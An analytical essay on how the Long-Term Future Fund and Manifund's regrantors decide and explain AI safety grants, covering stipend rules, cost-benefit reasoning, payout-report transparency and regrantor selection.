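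A reader of the payout report asked why the fund used industry pay as its benchmark when so many grantees did academic research. One reply was that professors are partly rewarded with prestige and job security, which the LTFF could not offer. Others looked up the salaries of computer science professors at the University of California, Berkeley. One person's first result was more than $300,000, and another's was about $150,000. Seventy percent of those salaries is more than $210,000 and about $105,000, respectively, so people could still disagree widely about a benchmark that anyone can look up.

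That is still far less uncertainty than in the upskilling calculation, where plausible inputs changed the answer by a factor of 60. A manager can look up the salaries of software engineers in London in a few minutes, and the applicant can correct a mistake, but nobody can look up the chance that an applicant will become a good researcher. The managers seem to have relied on a formula when they could check its inputs and on judgment otherwise.

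But the stipend rule only estimates what it costs to attract someone. If two applicants are equally likely to do useful research but have job offers of $300,000 and $100,000, the rule suggests stipends of $210,000 and $70,000. The breakeven comparison then requires the first applicant to do three times as much good as the second to be an equally good use of money. A manager who decides that someone is worth funding before settling the amount may need to reconsider after calculating the stipend.

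After FTX collapsed, Habryka was unsure whether the rule was still right. If the fund paid much less, it would lose some talented people but be better able to survive a sudden loss of funding. Habryka also thought that growing public concern about AI might bring in more money, or attract more talent and push wages down. Whether to pay less depends on who would leave. If the fund cut a $140,000 stipend to $100,000, it could support ten people for about the price of seven, but this would be a bad trade if the three or four best applicants went to technology companies instead.

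### Would more calculation have helped?

Zhang wanted funders to do much more explicit calculation. Zhang thought good funders would have "detailed internal estimates of the value of various grants and grantmakers", careful reviews of past grants, and models of when one funder does better than another. Zhang said that funders in effective altruism weren't competent enough for this, and offered rougher comparisons instead.

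By these comparisons, the LTFF's marginal grants were at least as good as those of any other fairly large funder concerned with the long-term future. Zhang thought they were noticeably better than those of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another AI safety funder, because some of that fund's grants looked rather bad and Zhang had seen little sign of extra successes to make up for them. As weak evidence in the LTFF's favor, Zhang noted that other funders had given it money to distribute but it had never done the same for them. Zhang cautioned that this might instead be because the LTFF was hungrier for power or less humble, and that no other institution had yet offered to fill its funding gap.

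Zhang's argument about the Survival and Flourishing Fund depends on how much good its best grants did, since one large success could outweigh many bad grants. Without even a rough estimate of that, donors could only decide whether to trust the impression of Zhang, who was raising money for the LTFF at the time.

Donors outside the field had an even harder comparison to make. One reader of the payout report, whose organization treats patients in rural Uganda, found it hard to accept $100,000 for one person to spend six months on AI safety when the same money could treat more than 50,000 patients, at about $2 each. Comparing an AI safety grant with a breakeven AI safety grant doesn't help this reader, who would need an estimate of what the breakeven grant itself achieves. The reader attributed the difficulty to different outlooks within effective altruism and was still grateful for the written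 explanations.

A written calculation also makes it easier to see which disagreements matter. At Zhang's session, someone argued that if there was a 10% chance of AGI by 2024, funders should move most of their money from alignment research to campaigns for a global moratorium. One manager doubted that putting the 10% chance a few years earlier or later would change the fund's decisions.

The upskilling example can test part of this. If there is a 10% chance that AGI arrives before the new researcher has done anything useful, the expected value of the stipend falls from $60,000 to $54,000, which is still 1.35 times its cost. So the manager's view holds up for this invented grant. But if AGI is likely to arrive so early that it halves the researcher's useful career, the value of each additional researcher falls to $300,000 and the ratio to 0.75. The fund should then stop paying for this kind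 of training. To assess the reader's main point, that a moratorium campaign would be a better use of the money, a manager would also have to estimate the campaign's chance of success.

The best argument for writing numbers down may be that managers could later learn from them, even if the numbers were poor. If a manager gives each of 100 applicants a 15% chance of becoming a researcher, about 15 should become one. If only five do, the manager was almost certainly too optimistic, because bad luck would rarely produce so few. An average score of 3.1 can't be tested this way because it doesn't predict a specific outcome. The fund made 263 grants in the year to March 2023, easily enough for such a test, though the managers would have had to wait several years for the results.

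The main objection to explicit calculation is the time it takes. Evaluators had between one and three and a half hours for an average application. Spending one more hour on a calculation for each of that year's 878 applications would have taken up 29% of the fund's roughly 3,000 staff hours. Applicants were already complaining about delays, and for most applications, a manager would probably have learned more by spending that hour calling a reference.

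The extra hour would not have made the guesses more accurate either. When a reader asked about grants in metaphilosophy, which studies how philosophers can make progress on their questions, one manager was confused about how anyone could know whether a person was making substantive progress. The reader answered that a funder could judge the arguments or rely on other people's judgment, and agreed that there was no more objective method at the time. A manager could still have put a probability of success into a formula, but the probability would have come from the same judgment.

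The managers could sometimes give a quick view without any calculation. When asked about organizations that study the long-term interests of animals and digital minds, Zhang thought that junior researchers who start on these topics fairly often go on to important work elsewhere in the field, which might justify funding some training programs. Zhang had not made a back-of-the-envelope calculation and stressed that the details of each program would matter. This quick view was enough to tell potential applicants that they had a chance, but a decision on a real program would have needed more analysis.

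Whether a calculation is worth an hour of a manager's time depends mostly on the size of the grant. Suppose the hour costs $100, a calculation reverses one decision in a hundred, and each reversal gains value equal to a fifth of the grant. The calculation is then worth about $70 for a $35,000 grant, which is close to the LTFF's average, and $1,000 for a $500,000 grant. If a calculation reversed one decision in twenty, it would be worth making even for the average grant. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth, because the fund didn't record what managers would have decided without their calculations.

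At the Long-Term Future Fund's 2020 session, the managers made a similar distinction between small and large grants. Habryka thought the fund's process worked well for small projects, and for established organizations that other evaluators knew. But the fund did not have the staff to judge whether a new organization deserved $1 million a year, or even $500,000, and three organizations at $500,000 each would have used almost its whole budget. Another manager agreed that the process was too light for large grants, but was more hopeful that the fund could learn to make them, and suggested splitting it into two teams, with a different evaluation method for larger grants.

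## What the payout reports give as reasons

The Long-Term Future Fund explained some of its real grants in payout reports, which usually name the recipient, the amount and the manager who argued for the grant. The April 2019 report covers a single round. A much longer report covers January 2022 to April 2023, and another covers the eleven months to March 2024. This last report seems to be the most recent with written reasons, although the fund kept making grants until 2026.

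### How many grants the managers explained

| Period | Grants | Explained in prose | Withheld at the grantee's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2019 | 23 | 23 | none mentioned |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | 327 | 15 | 52 |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 141 | 6 | 13 |

In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund gave reasons for every grant. In the second period its managers did so for just under 5% of grants, and in the third for just over 4%. (The fund had not yet paid three of the 15 grants it explained in the second period, so that share is slightly too high.)

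Those 15 grants averaged about $107,000, roughly three times the average grant for the period. But size alone did not determine which grants got an explanation. The largest grant EA Funds listed, $401,537 to the Centre for the Governance of AI, got one line about salaries and overheads for a new academic group, while a $10,000 research retreat got two sentences of reasons.

Skyler Crossman received $130,000 in December 2022 to develop a global rationality organization. This grant was also published with a one-line description, without the managers' reasoning. Four months later Crossman received another $22,000 for meetups of readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten, and Oliver Habryka explained that grant. Habryka was confused about how a fund with the LTFF's aims should relate to such groups, but went ahead without resolving this because the grant was fairly small.

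The 52 withheld grants were worth $1.41 million, or about $27,000 each, and made up 16% of grants and 12% of the money. Another 70 or so of the roughly 260 grants in the public list went to recipients identified only as "Anonymous". These were worth about $2.1 million, including $250,000 for a large conference. For the third period, Zhang and colleagues reported 13 withheld grants and 25 anonymized ones, which together made up 25% of the money. Withholding had been rarer before. In the second half of 2021, the Long-Term Future Fund withheld 2 grants and had 34 grantees in total.

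In comments on the April 2023 report, a fund manager wrote that few requests for privacy had to do with dangerous information, and that most came from people who didn't want their connection to effective altruism to become widely known. The manager wondered whether donors would like to restrict their money to public grants. A commenter objected that this would change nothing unless almost everyone did it, because the fund could pay for private grants with other people's donations.

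The manager answered that if 10% of the money goes to anonymous grants and 80% of donations are restricted to public ones, half of the remaining donors' money will go to anonymous grants, which few of them will like. The following year, withheld and anonymized grants made up 25% of the money, so the same restriction would have left too little to fund them all.

### Three bets on people

Habryka recommended $220,000 for a year of research by Alex Turner, although he disagreed "pretty strongly" with the direction of most of Turner's work. Part of the money was for shard theory, an account of how training gives an AI system its values, and Habryka was not very excited about it. But he thought the fund's grants to Turner were probably among its best in recent years.

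Habryka's reason was that Turner had produced more insight than he expected from an approach he had often thought would be fruitless. He saw such results as evidence that he had been partly wrong, so he considered them more important to encourage than work whose effects he could already predict. This is a sensible rule for an evaluator who knows his view of a research field may be mistaken, but readers can't check how well it applied here because Habryka wrote that he lacked the space and time to explain how the research had changed his mind.

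Endorsements from other researchers had overcome similar doubts about Turner's 2019 grant. The 2023 explanation doesn't mention any endorsements, but by then Habryka had several years of Turner's results to judge.

Habryka still relied on other people's judgment when deciding on Vanessa Kosoy's grant. The $100,000 grant covered half of Kosoy's stipend for two years, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older alignment organization, paid the other half. Kosoy works on a mathematical theory of learning agents. Habryka had engaged little with the theory's central ideas and had found nobody who could explain them fairly straightforwardly. But he had received "a decent number" of positive references, and Kosoy's contributions to online discussions suggested a deep understanding of alignment.

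Habryka guessed that the research would expose confusions in how people expect machine intelligence to work, but he didn't particularly trust this prediction. That admission shows how little the decision depended on his own assessment of the theory. It would have helped to know who the referees were, because if some of them worked at MIRI, their praise and MIRI's decision to pay half the stipend would be largely the same evidence.

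Linchuan Zhang's case for giving Manifold Markets $200,000 also had little to do with the project itself. The grant paid three founders for four months, a rate of $200,000 per person per year. Zhang gave two main reasons. The money would bring three engineers of roughly Google's standard into work for the long-term future, when they might otherwise have earned money to donate or done something less useful. It would also support a team that worked well together, and Zhang thought effective altruism lacked such teams. Zhang recommended the grant for these reasons, without deciding whether betting with play money would do much good.

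A bet of this kind is hard to test, because if the website had failed, Zhang could reasonably have said that the team was still valuable and would build something else. A fairer test would be whether the three founders were still doing useful work some years later, and how much of it they would have done without the grant.

In an addendum of June 2023, Zhang expressed more confusion about the grant's value, for two reasons. Startup valuations had fallen since Zhang recommended the grant, and effective altruism had lost much of its funding, so $200,000 had become a bigger sacrifice. Both are good reasons to hesitate over a similar grant in 2023, but much weaker reasons to think that Zhang had made a mistake in February 2022, when money was plentiful.

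### Two questions and a discount

Thomas Larsen, a guest fund manager, explained a decision more systematically. A team of four had asked for $167,480 to continue a project on detecting dishonesty in AI systems. Larsen named two cruxes, or questions that would decide the matter: whether the project would help with alignment if it succeeded, and how likely this team was to succeed.

The team wanted to extend *Discovering Latent Knowledge*, in which Burns and colleagues look for a direction in a language model's internal activity that represents whether a statement is true. Their method uses the fact that the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to one. The team proposed to consider two statements at once, which would supply more constraints. (For instance, "p and q" can never be more probable than p alone.)

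On the first question, Larsen expected a deception detector to improve monitoring slightly at best. If developers trained a model against the detector, the detector would stop working, so they could use it to discover deception but not to remove it. Larsen still thought a warning from the detector might help people argue for a pause before AI became more dangerous.

The answer to the second question was also lukewarm. The team had done reasonable work during SERI MATS, but its application was not very specific, none of its members had an established research record, and its two best ideas "don't seem amazing". Strong references from Burns and the alignment researcher John Wentworth made Larsen a lot more excited. Larsen also liked the idea of new teams trying alignment research.

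The two answers have to be multiplied together, and neither sounds high. The grant cost as much as four or five average LTFF grants. Larsen might well have thought it was worth that much, but the explanation contains no comparison with other uses of the money. The references seem to have mattered most. Burns was well placed to judge whether the team understood the method, but also had an obvious reason to welcome people who wanted to build on it.

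Caleb Parikh's explanation of a $72,827 grant to the AI company Conjecture is the only one of the 15 that explicitly adjusts for cost-effectiveness. Conjecture wanted to hold a two-day workshop in Japan for about 40 people, half of them alignment researchers from the US and UK and half AI researchers, mostly senior people from Japan. Parikh knew of very little work to interest strong Asian research communities in AI safety, and trusted Conjecture to organize the event well.

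Parikh worried that the workshop might increase the influence of a company whose leadership Parikh had doubts about. Parikh also worried that an organization with flexible funds has an incentive to ask for money for its most attractive project, which it might have paid for anyway, and then spend the savings on something worse. Because of these worries, Parikh treated the grant as about a quarter as cost-effective as it would otherwise have been, but warned that this discount wasn't particularly reliable.

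A discount this large has the same effect as multiplying the cost by four, so Parikh had to judge the workshop as if it cost $7,300 per participant instead of about $1,800. To be worth funding, the workshop must have looked at least four times as good as a breakeven grant before the discount. The explanation doesn't include that initial estimate or how much each worry contributed to the discount, so a reader who disagreed about Conjecture's leadership could not work out a revised figure.

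### How explanations differed between managers

The 2019 report covers every grant, but some explanations are very short. Alex Zhu recommended $30,000 each for three independent researchers. Zhu described their projects, then gave much the same reasons for all three, saying that the research directions were promising and that Zhu had learned a lot about AI safety from talking with them. Matt Wage explained a $40,000 grant to Shahar Avin in two sentences, citing Avin's past work and recommendations from several people the managers trusted.

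Habryka wrote 15 of the 23 explanations, and some are many paragraphs long. One covers $28,000 to give copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan novel that teaches scientific reasoning, to about 650 participants in two mathematics olympiads. Habryka considered how the book affects its readers, whether olympiad participants were a good audience, and whether the team could carry out the plan. He called the last of these the weakest link, because he didn't know the applicant and had no strong endorsement.

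The evidence on the first question may have been even weaker. Habryka relied mainly on the fact that a substantial number of leading people in his community, including some of the fund's own managers, had joined because of the book. But hundreds of thousands of people had read it, and the managers would naturally hear about the ones who joined. If one reader in 1,000 went on to do useful work because of the book, the 650 copies would produce 0.65 such people, at about $43,000 each. That might be a good price, especially if young mathematicians are more receptive than other readers, but Habryka didn't make such an estimate.

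Habryka was equally frank about the largest grant of the round, $150,000 to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning. He thought the workshops had done a lot of good but expected them to get worse, since the founders had left, the remaining staff seemed less interested in the introductory workshops, and CFAR was struggling to attract talented people. He supported the grant largely because CFAR had skipped its usual fundraiser and might otherwise have to lay off much of its staff before the next round. He also disclosed that LessWrong, the website he ran, received operational support from CFAR, which technically made him a CFAR employee.

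In the report for 2023 and 2024, Zhang and colleagues described an open disagreement over a $99,330 grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development, a nonprofit that maintained about 15 websites and other projects for people interested in AI safety. The principal investigator strongly supported the grant, but two other managers who had examined it in detail were not convinced that it met the bar for funding.

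Habryka wasn't excited about any single one of the group's projects but had heard of many people it had helped. Other managers worried that the group was trying to do too much, and that people who first encountered AI safety through its websites might be unimpressed by the whole field. The grant still passed a vote, which fits the fund's tendency to back a project when one manager is excited about it and the others are more neutral.

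Zhang also explained an anonymous grant, so that donors would know something about this part of the fund's work. The grant was a $17,000 top-up for a researcher studying security risks from new biotechnology, who had found most of the money elsewhere. An academic in the field and a biosecurity researcher outside academia both thought well of the plan and the applicant. Zhang was uncomfortable with how much the decision relied on advisers, but guessed that this might have been the fund's best biosecurity grant of the year, or at least in the top three. Readers can't check this, because they don't know who the researcher is or the details of the work.

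### A count of the reasons

The table below classifies the reasons given in the 15 explanations from January 2022 to April 2023. One clear sentence is enough to count an explanation under a heading, and most count under several. Praise for someone's ability without an example doesn't count as past work, and general remarks about stipend policy don't count as counterfactuals.

| Kind of reason | What counts | Explanations |
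|---|---|---|
| Past work | Earlier work or achievements of the people the grant supports | 12 |
| Theory of change | A route from the project to some wider benefit | 12 |
| References | Someone vouching for the applicant | 3 |
| Other outside opinions | Views of users, participants or critics | 4 |
| Counterfactual | What the applicant would do, or where the money would go, without the grant | 3 |
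| Numerical estimate of benefit | A figure for the benefit, chance of success or cost-effectiveness | 1 |

Managers cited references only for Kosoy, for the team working on latent knowledge, and for Joseph Bloom, who received $50,000 for interpretability research. They discussed what would have happened without the grant only for Manifold, Conjecture and Bloom. The only number in their reasons is Parikh's discount for Conjecture, and no manager published a full estimate of a grant's benefit.

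The $195,000 grant to Leap Laboratories, a new interpretability organization, is a borderline case. Matthew Gray, who supported it, wrote that the field seemed to need methods that work on any kind of model, but he didn't say how such methods would make AI safer. A more generous reader might count this as a theory of change, which would bring that count to 13. The $10,000 retreat doesn't fit under any heading, because Gray's reason was that such retreats are productive and cheap.

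Counting mentions also doesn't show how much each reason mattered. Kosoy's references were close to decisive. Daniel Filan's application included survey results on how people rated his podcast, but Asya Bergal didn't look at them closely because she already expected to fund it.

Even with those limits, past work clearly mattered a lot, which fits the managers' habit of relying on an applicant's record when they could not judge the research. References may be used in more decisions than appear in the public explanations, since referees often expect their comments to stay private.

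The managers guessed that they made explicit calculations for 5% to 20% of grants, which would be one to three grants in a group of this size. The lack of numbers is consistent with that guess, but a manager could easily have made a calculation and left it out of the report.

The small number of counterfactuals is more surprising, since whether a grant is worth making can depend on what the applicant would do without it. Larsen discussed this for Bloom in a few sentences. Without the grant, Bloom would probably have looked for other funding and then for a job as a research engineer at an AI safety organization. Larsen thought such a job would generally be more productive than independent research, and encouraged Bloom to apply. But the jobs were so competitive that Bloom would probably not get one, and in that case Larsen thought paying for independent work was a great use of money. Most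 of the other explanations don't show whether the manager considered such alternatives.

### What the explanations leave out

Managers wrote these explanations after making their decisions, sometimes long after. The April 2023 report gives the fund's reserves as of 3 July 2023, so it was still being written about 18 months after the earliest grants it covers. The fund didn't publish its reasons for grants from the second half of 2021 until August 2022. By then a manager knows how a project is going, and may misremember how confident they were when they decided.

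Zhang's notes on Manifold are dated March 2022, a month after the decision, and by then Zhang had gone from feeling "shaky" about the grant to feeling "really good". The case for SERI MATS includes the program's growth since the fund first supported it, which nobody could have known about at that point. Some managers did separate what they knew when they decided from what they learned later. Habryka mentioned a helpful podcast interview with Kosoy but noted that it had not come out when he evaluated the grant.

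The person who explained a grant in the report was not always the one who had argued for it. Parikh explained the SERI MATS grant, which Bergal had originally evaluated. Zhang wrote all six explanations for 2023 and 2024, and the principal investigators reviewed them. In 2019 readers usually saw only the reasons of a grant's strongest supporter, though a colleague who gave the same grant a score of 3 might have had quite different reasons.

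Another problem is which grants the managers chose to explain. At least ten of the 15 explanations from the second period concern decisions from January to April 2023, although those months account for less than 30% of the listed grants. None concerns a listed grant from August to December 2022. The managers may have written about the grants they remembered best, which would be harmless, but they may also have preferred grants they were proud of. Zhang and colleagues warned that their six highlighted grants were probably unrepresentative of the average grant, "and certainly of our marginal grant".

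The reports also give reasons only for successful applications. A rare exception is Habryka's feedback on the EA Hotel, which he posted in the comments on the 2019 report. The hotel offered people in effective altruism nearly free accommodation in Blackpool. One of his concerns was that it had been too eager for publicity. The founder replied that journalists had approached the hotel, that *The Economist* had gone ahead even though he had asked for more time, and that the hotel had since turned down about 20 requests. Habryka then accepted that his point was mostly false.

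Habryka had other concerns and was already inclined to support the hotel in the next round, so this mistake may not have changed the outcome. But the founder could correct it only because Habryka had told him the reason. Managers probably made similar mistakes about other unsuccessful applicants, who seldom got any feedback.

Politeness in the reports is harder to detect. Managers and grantees belonged to the same small community, and a doubt in a public report could hurt someone's next application. Bergal tried to reduce this risk by telling readers not to take the fund's reservations as a sign of what Open Philanthropy, her employer, would decide. Some grantees also seem to have commented before publication. Zhang's explanation of a grant to Solomon Sia, who was studying how the US regulates prediction markets, includes a note on where Sia and a collaborator disagreed with Zhang.

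Ten of the 15 explanations include at least one doubt, so the managers were not simply flattering people. But most of these doubts concern a research direction, a strategy or the manager's own understanding. Apart from the remarks about Conjecture's leadership, the explanations contain very little criticism of anyone's character or talent. This is partly because the fund had rejected the applicants it thought least of. Grantees could also ask the fund to leave their grant out of the report, so anyone who expected an embarrassing explanation could avoid one.

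Some of the text in the payout reports served purposes other than explaining grants. The fund's lawyers asked for the appendices on stipends and eligibility, and a manager said in the comments that parts of them were a compromise with others at Effective Ventures. Descriptions of a grant can also differ. Zhang explained a $71,000 stipend for Sia to provide "consultation and recommendations", while the grant list has $138,000 for Sia to "lobby" the regulator and legalize prediction markets. Readers can't tell whether these are two grants or two versions of one.

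### How open was the fund?

The fund's reputation for openness comes mainly from Habryka's explanations in 2019. He thought funders in effective altruism gave too little feedback, and he tried to give "the real reasons" for his recommendations even when he could think of others that were easier to defend in public. One reader found his explanations more transparent and informative than a typical GiveWell report. Others said the explanations made them think better of the fund.

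The openness of the 2019 report drew criticism. Some of its more than 180 comments were harsh, and several readers worried about the effect. One predicted that the criticism would make people less willing to become grantmakers, even less willing to publish their reasons, and least willing to discuss them. Grantees might also stop agreeing to public explanations. Habryka was quite happy with the discussion.

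The later decline was probably due more to the fund's growth than to the critics. If each explanation takes two hours, covering all 327 grants from the second period would have taken about 650 hours, a sixth of the roughly 4,000 hours that 1.5 full-time staff work in 16 months. Applicants were already waiting too long for answers.

The later reports are still unusually frank in places. Zhang and colleagues printed an objection from a senior AI safety researcher who had seen a draft and thought it overrated some research by LTFF grantees compared with similar work at Anthropic. Zhang found the objection plausible and admitted lacking the expertise to settle it. But the fund was this frank about only a small and shrinking part of its work, and the explanations it did publish are easy to miss because the public grants database doesn't include them.

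The fund already had better evidence of its reasons in the principal investigators' assessments, which were written without hindsight. Publishing a random sample of them, with the scores, would probably have taken less time than writing new explanations. But the managers wrote them for colleagues, and many grantees might have refused to let strangers read them. The managers would probably also have written more carefully and less honestly if they had known that their assessments might become public.

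## How Manifund delegates decisions to individual regrantors

On Manifund, one regrantor can approve a grant that at least two people would normally have seen at the Long-Term Future Fund. Regrantors spend their budgets without a vote and explain each choice on a public page, where the applicant, other regrantors and members of the public can reply.

### How the money reaches a project

A grant takes six steps:

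1. Donors give money to Manifund's charity, either for the whole program or for particular regrantors. Manifund asks large donors for an extra 5% to cover its own costs.
2. Manifund picks the regrantors, though donors can nominate their own.
3. Each regrantor receives a budget.
4. An applicant posts a project on the website, with a plan and a list of costs. Sometimes a regrantor has already approached the applicant and asked for the post.
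5. The regrantor commits some money and writes a comment with the reasons.
6. Manifund checks the grant and pays it out.

Manifund does a light final check on each grant a regrantor recommends. When it launched the program in 2023, it said it would check whether a grant was legitimate, legal and in line with its mission. Manifund can veto any grant for any reason, but it promises to defer strongly to its regrantors. Regrantors may fund their own projects, though Manifund reviews those grants more closely. The money can arrive less than a week after a regrantor recommends a grant, while the LTFF's median applicant waited 29 days just for an answer.

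Manifund publishes the recipient, amount, regrantor and reasons for every grant, and sends applicants who need privacy to other funders. This rules out a sizable group of projects, since a quarter of the LTFF's money in 2023 and 2024 went to grants that it withheld from publication or anonymized. Making regrantors' budgets public also attracts requests for money. A moderator removed a comment from one regrantor's profile because Manifund had asked people not to beg for donations there.

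### The Future Fund's experiment

Manifund's regranting program copies one that the FTX Future Fund ran in 2022. That February, *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* (leopold and Beckstead, 2022) announced budgets of $250,000 to a few million dollars for part-time grantmakers to spend in about six months. The Future Fund had already invited 21 people to test the idea. Nick Beckstead had been the LTFF's first manager.

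According to the Future Fund's update, more than 100 regrantors had budgets by mid-June, some as small as $100,000. The fund had set aside more than $100 million for the experiment, and regrantors had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million. Eleven grants of $500,000 or more accounted for about three quarters of that money. Manifund's launch post says the program distributed about $100 million, which seems too high unless spending sped up greatly over the summer.

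Staff screened each recommendation, mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and usually replied within 72 hours. One regrantor read a law student's paper on biological weapons and offered to pay the student, Braden Leach, to work full-time on biosecurity policy. The fund approved the $175,000 grant within 24 hours, before Leach had to answer a law firm's job offer.

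The Future Fund said it wouldn't have known about most of these opportunities by default, but would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the grants, by dollar value, without giving the regrantors' opinions much weight. So the regrantors seem to have contributed mainly by finding projects, and the staff usually agreed with their judgment after seeing the projects.

The way the fund paid regrantors may have encouraged this agreement. It paid them for the volume and quality of their grants, and part of the payment depended on whether the fund later supported the same projects itself. This gave regrantors a reason to choose projects the staff would like.

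More than half of the regrantors had made no grants by June, while a few had spent their whole budgets and received more money. The update also reports that regranting took the fund's own team less than half as much time per dollar as its open call for applications. That comparison leaves out the hours that regrantors spent.

Manifund kept the individual budgets from the Future Fund's regranting program, but opened the program to any donor and made all the grants public. Its first regrantors were volunteers, partly because Austin Chen suspected that the Future Fund's payments to regrantors had created bad incentives.

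### Choosing people instead of projects

The LTFF's managers had to decide which of several hundred applications to fund. Manifund's staff mostly have to decide which dozen or so people should have a budget, and Manifund calls this the most important choice that it and its donors face. For 2025 it looked for four things:

- **Taste.** Good regrantors have a record of finding undervalued people and projects early.
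- **Capacity.** They should have at least five hours a month to talk to grantees and write up grants.
- **Coverage.** They should know places, subjects or organizations that other funders miss.
- **Little access to other funding.** Someone who already makes grants, or advises rich donors, might spend the budget on projects that would have found money anyway.

In its 2026 list, Manifund wants each regrantor to have at least one of taste, "dealflow" and "hustle". Dealflow is an investing term for a steady supply of opportunities. A manager who meets many young researchers at work has more of it than someone who works alone.

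Taste is the hardest of these to check. Manifund compares regranting to angel investing, where the usual advice is to bet on founders more than ideas, and tells regrantors to "fund people, not projects". A donor who follows this advice is therefore trusting Manifund to choose a regrantor who judges people well.

The table shows the budgets by year. The 2024 figures come from an unchecked entry in Longterm Wiki, and the last row shows planned budgets.

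| Program | Regrantors | Budget for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future Fund, 2022 | more than 100 | $100,000 to a few million | more than $100M set aside |
| Manifund, 2023 | 14 at launch | $50,000 to $400,000 | about $2M |
| Manifund, 2024 | 13 | about $120,000 on average | about $1.55M |
| Manifund, 2025 | 10 at first, then 13 | $100,000 or more | about $2.1M |
| Manifund, 2026, if it raises $5M | 35 | $50,000 or $200,000 | $5M |

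In 2023, the anonymous donor who provided most of the money nominated the regrantors with $400,000 budgets, and Manifund's team chose those with $50,000 budgets. *Manifund Regranting Program*, Chen's application for more funding, proposed budgets for 5 to 20 "offbeat individuals" who might have no connection to effective altruism.

The 2026 wish list includes 34 people, not all of whom had agreed to take part. They include former LTFF managers, such as Linchuan Zhang and Oliver Habryka, and several people whose projects began with Manifund grants. Manifund mostly avoided professional grantmakers in 2025, but it now welcomes them because they sometimes come across projects that are too small or too strange for their employers.

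Regrantors who make exciting grants can get more money. The public Manifund account of Neel Nanda, a regrantor who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, shows two deposits of $250,000 about a year apart, followed by deposits of $100,000 and $25,000. Nanda had given away a total of $587,394 by late 2026.

Donors can also reward regrantors directly. Guillem Lajara described a group of donors that planned to decide every three or four months which regrantors to support, based on their recent grants and track records. Four months is too soon to know whether a research grant has worked, so such a group will mostly be judging whether a regrantor's choices sound sensible.

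### Many small grants and a few large ones

According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million to 201 projects by July 2026. That averages about $15,400 per grant and $25,400 per project. The average per project is higher because several regrantors often support the same one.

The 2025 cycle, which ran from April 2025 to June 2026, had 146 grants, with a mean of $13,600 and a median of about $6,500. The four grants of $100,000 or more made up a quarter of the money, and the 72 grants of $5,000 or less made up 9%.

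Regrantors also use their budgets very differently. Ryan Kidd, who runs the MATS training program, made 38 grants in that cycle totaling about $215,000, many of them for travel or small events. Joel Becker, who worked at METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, made only 11 grants totaling about $351,000. Becker and Nanda together gave about 40% of the cycle's money, so its results will depend heavily on their judgment.

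Three of the ten regrantors Manifund announced for 2025, Lisa Thiergart, Aidan O'Gara and Tamay Besiroglu, made none of the 146 grants, possibly because they changed their minds or lacked time. Manifund doesn't benefit from a regrantor's good judgment if that person doesn't spend the budget.

### The reasons regrantors give

Forethought, which researches how society should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI, received the most money in the 2025 cycle, $365,000 from five regrantors. Nanda gave $200,000 after asking it to apply, and praised its high-level thinking about strategy. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, gave $100,000 and wrote that Forethought's work had suggested several new areas of research to Perez and some collaborators. Alexandra Bates gave $50,000 and believed Forethought was at least somewhat short of money. Lauren Mangla and Kidd gave a combined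 $15,000.

Perez's reason is the most useful of these to an outsider because it is based on something that happened. A researcher at a leading AI company read the work and changed plans because of it. It's less clear that Forethought needed regrantors. In its proposal, Forethought said it had raised $5.2 million in the past 12 months and that Longview Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving had recommended it to donors. The five regrantors added about 7% to that $5.2 million. Manifund advised in 2025 that an organization that has raised $1 million or more is a less exciting choice because the large funders should already know about it.

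Lyptus Research fits the advice much better. Its founder, Sean Peters, was a software engineer in Australia when Becker gave him $32,000 to change careers and then $41,000 for research. Peters and a colleague used the money to adapt METR's "time horizon" to hacking. This metric measures AI systems by how long the hardest tasks they can complete take human experts. They tested ten security professionals for comparison. A second line of work in the same proposal did not lead to a finished product.

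In its next proposal, *An early-stage AI safety research group based in Sydney, Australia*, Lyptus Research asked for $100,000 to keep three people working for two months while it registered as a charity. Becker paid all of it and later added $50,000, which used up Becker's budget.

In one of the most detailed comments on the site, Becker called Peters one of the most competent people building on METR's work and said the study compared favorably with similar work at the UK's AI Security Institute. Becker's serious criticism was that the newest models would probably solve all of the study's tasks, so Lyptus needed much harder ones. Becker also thought Peters kept asking for too little and should start by asking for $500,000, though Becker wasn't yet comfortable paying that much. After talking to a colleague, Becker publicly withdrew part of the advice and let Lyptus decide whether the harder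 tasks should be about hacking.

An LTFF manager might have reached the same view of Peters, but Peters would probably never have read it. Peters replied with budgets of $300,000 and $600,000 and explained what each would pay for.

Lightcone Infrastructure runs the website LessWrong and Lighthaven, a conference venue. It received $135,000 from four regrantors, two of whom, Mangla and Thomas Larsen, cited its trouble getting money from the usual funders. Marius Hobbhahn gave $25,000, about half of Hobbhahn's remaining budget. Hobbhahn had meant to spend the budget on individuals who study scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, but thought Lighthaven was worth supporting anyway.

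Other explanations are much shorter. Richard Ngo gave $100,000 to Apart Research, which introduces newcomers to AI safety research, and explained the grant in one sentence about the value of hands-on experiments. That is more than the LTFF published about most of its grants, but hardly enough for a donor to evaluate Ngo's judgment.

Neither the reasons Manifund quotes for its eight largest projects of the cycle nor Becker's long comment on Lyptus includes an estimate of benefit. The closest is a cost comparison from Gavin Leech, who gave $97,000 toward a feature film about people gradually losing control to AI. Leech knew the filmmakers' work and confirmed that their methods were more than ten times cheaper than ordinary film production.

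Outsiders can evaluate the projects because the proposals are public. When Marcus Abramovitch recommended a trial of electrical stunners to reduce the suffering of farmed shrimp, a forum user called Matt investigated its cost-effectiveness. Manifund reported that he concluded the trial might be worth supporting as a somewhat speculative bet. But Matt was a volunteer, and nobody has done the same for most of the other projects.

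### Do regrantors copy each other?

Regrantors sometimes fund a project because another regrantor has funded it. Evan Hubinger was the first to fund the research organization Timaeus in 2023, and Manifund says that Rachel Weinberg and Kidd added money because of his funding and endorsement. Manifund presents this as a benefit of belonging to a community of regrantors.

Deferring to another regrantor saves time, because a regrantor who trusts Hubinger can add $10,000 without repeating the investigation. But a donor who sees several names on a project may assume that each regrantor evaluated it independently, when one may have evaluated it and the others relied on that judgment.

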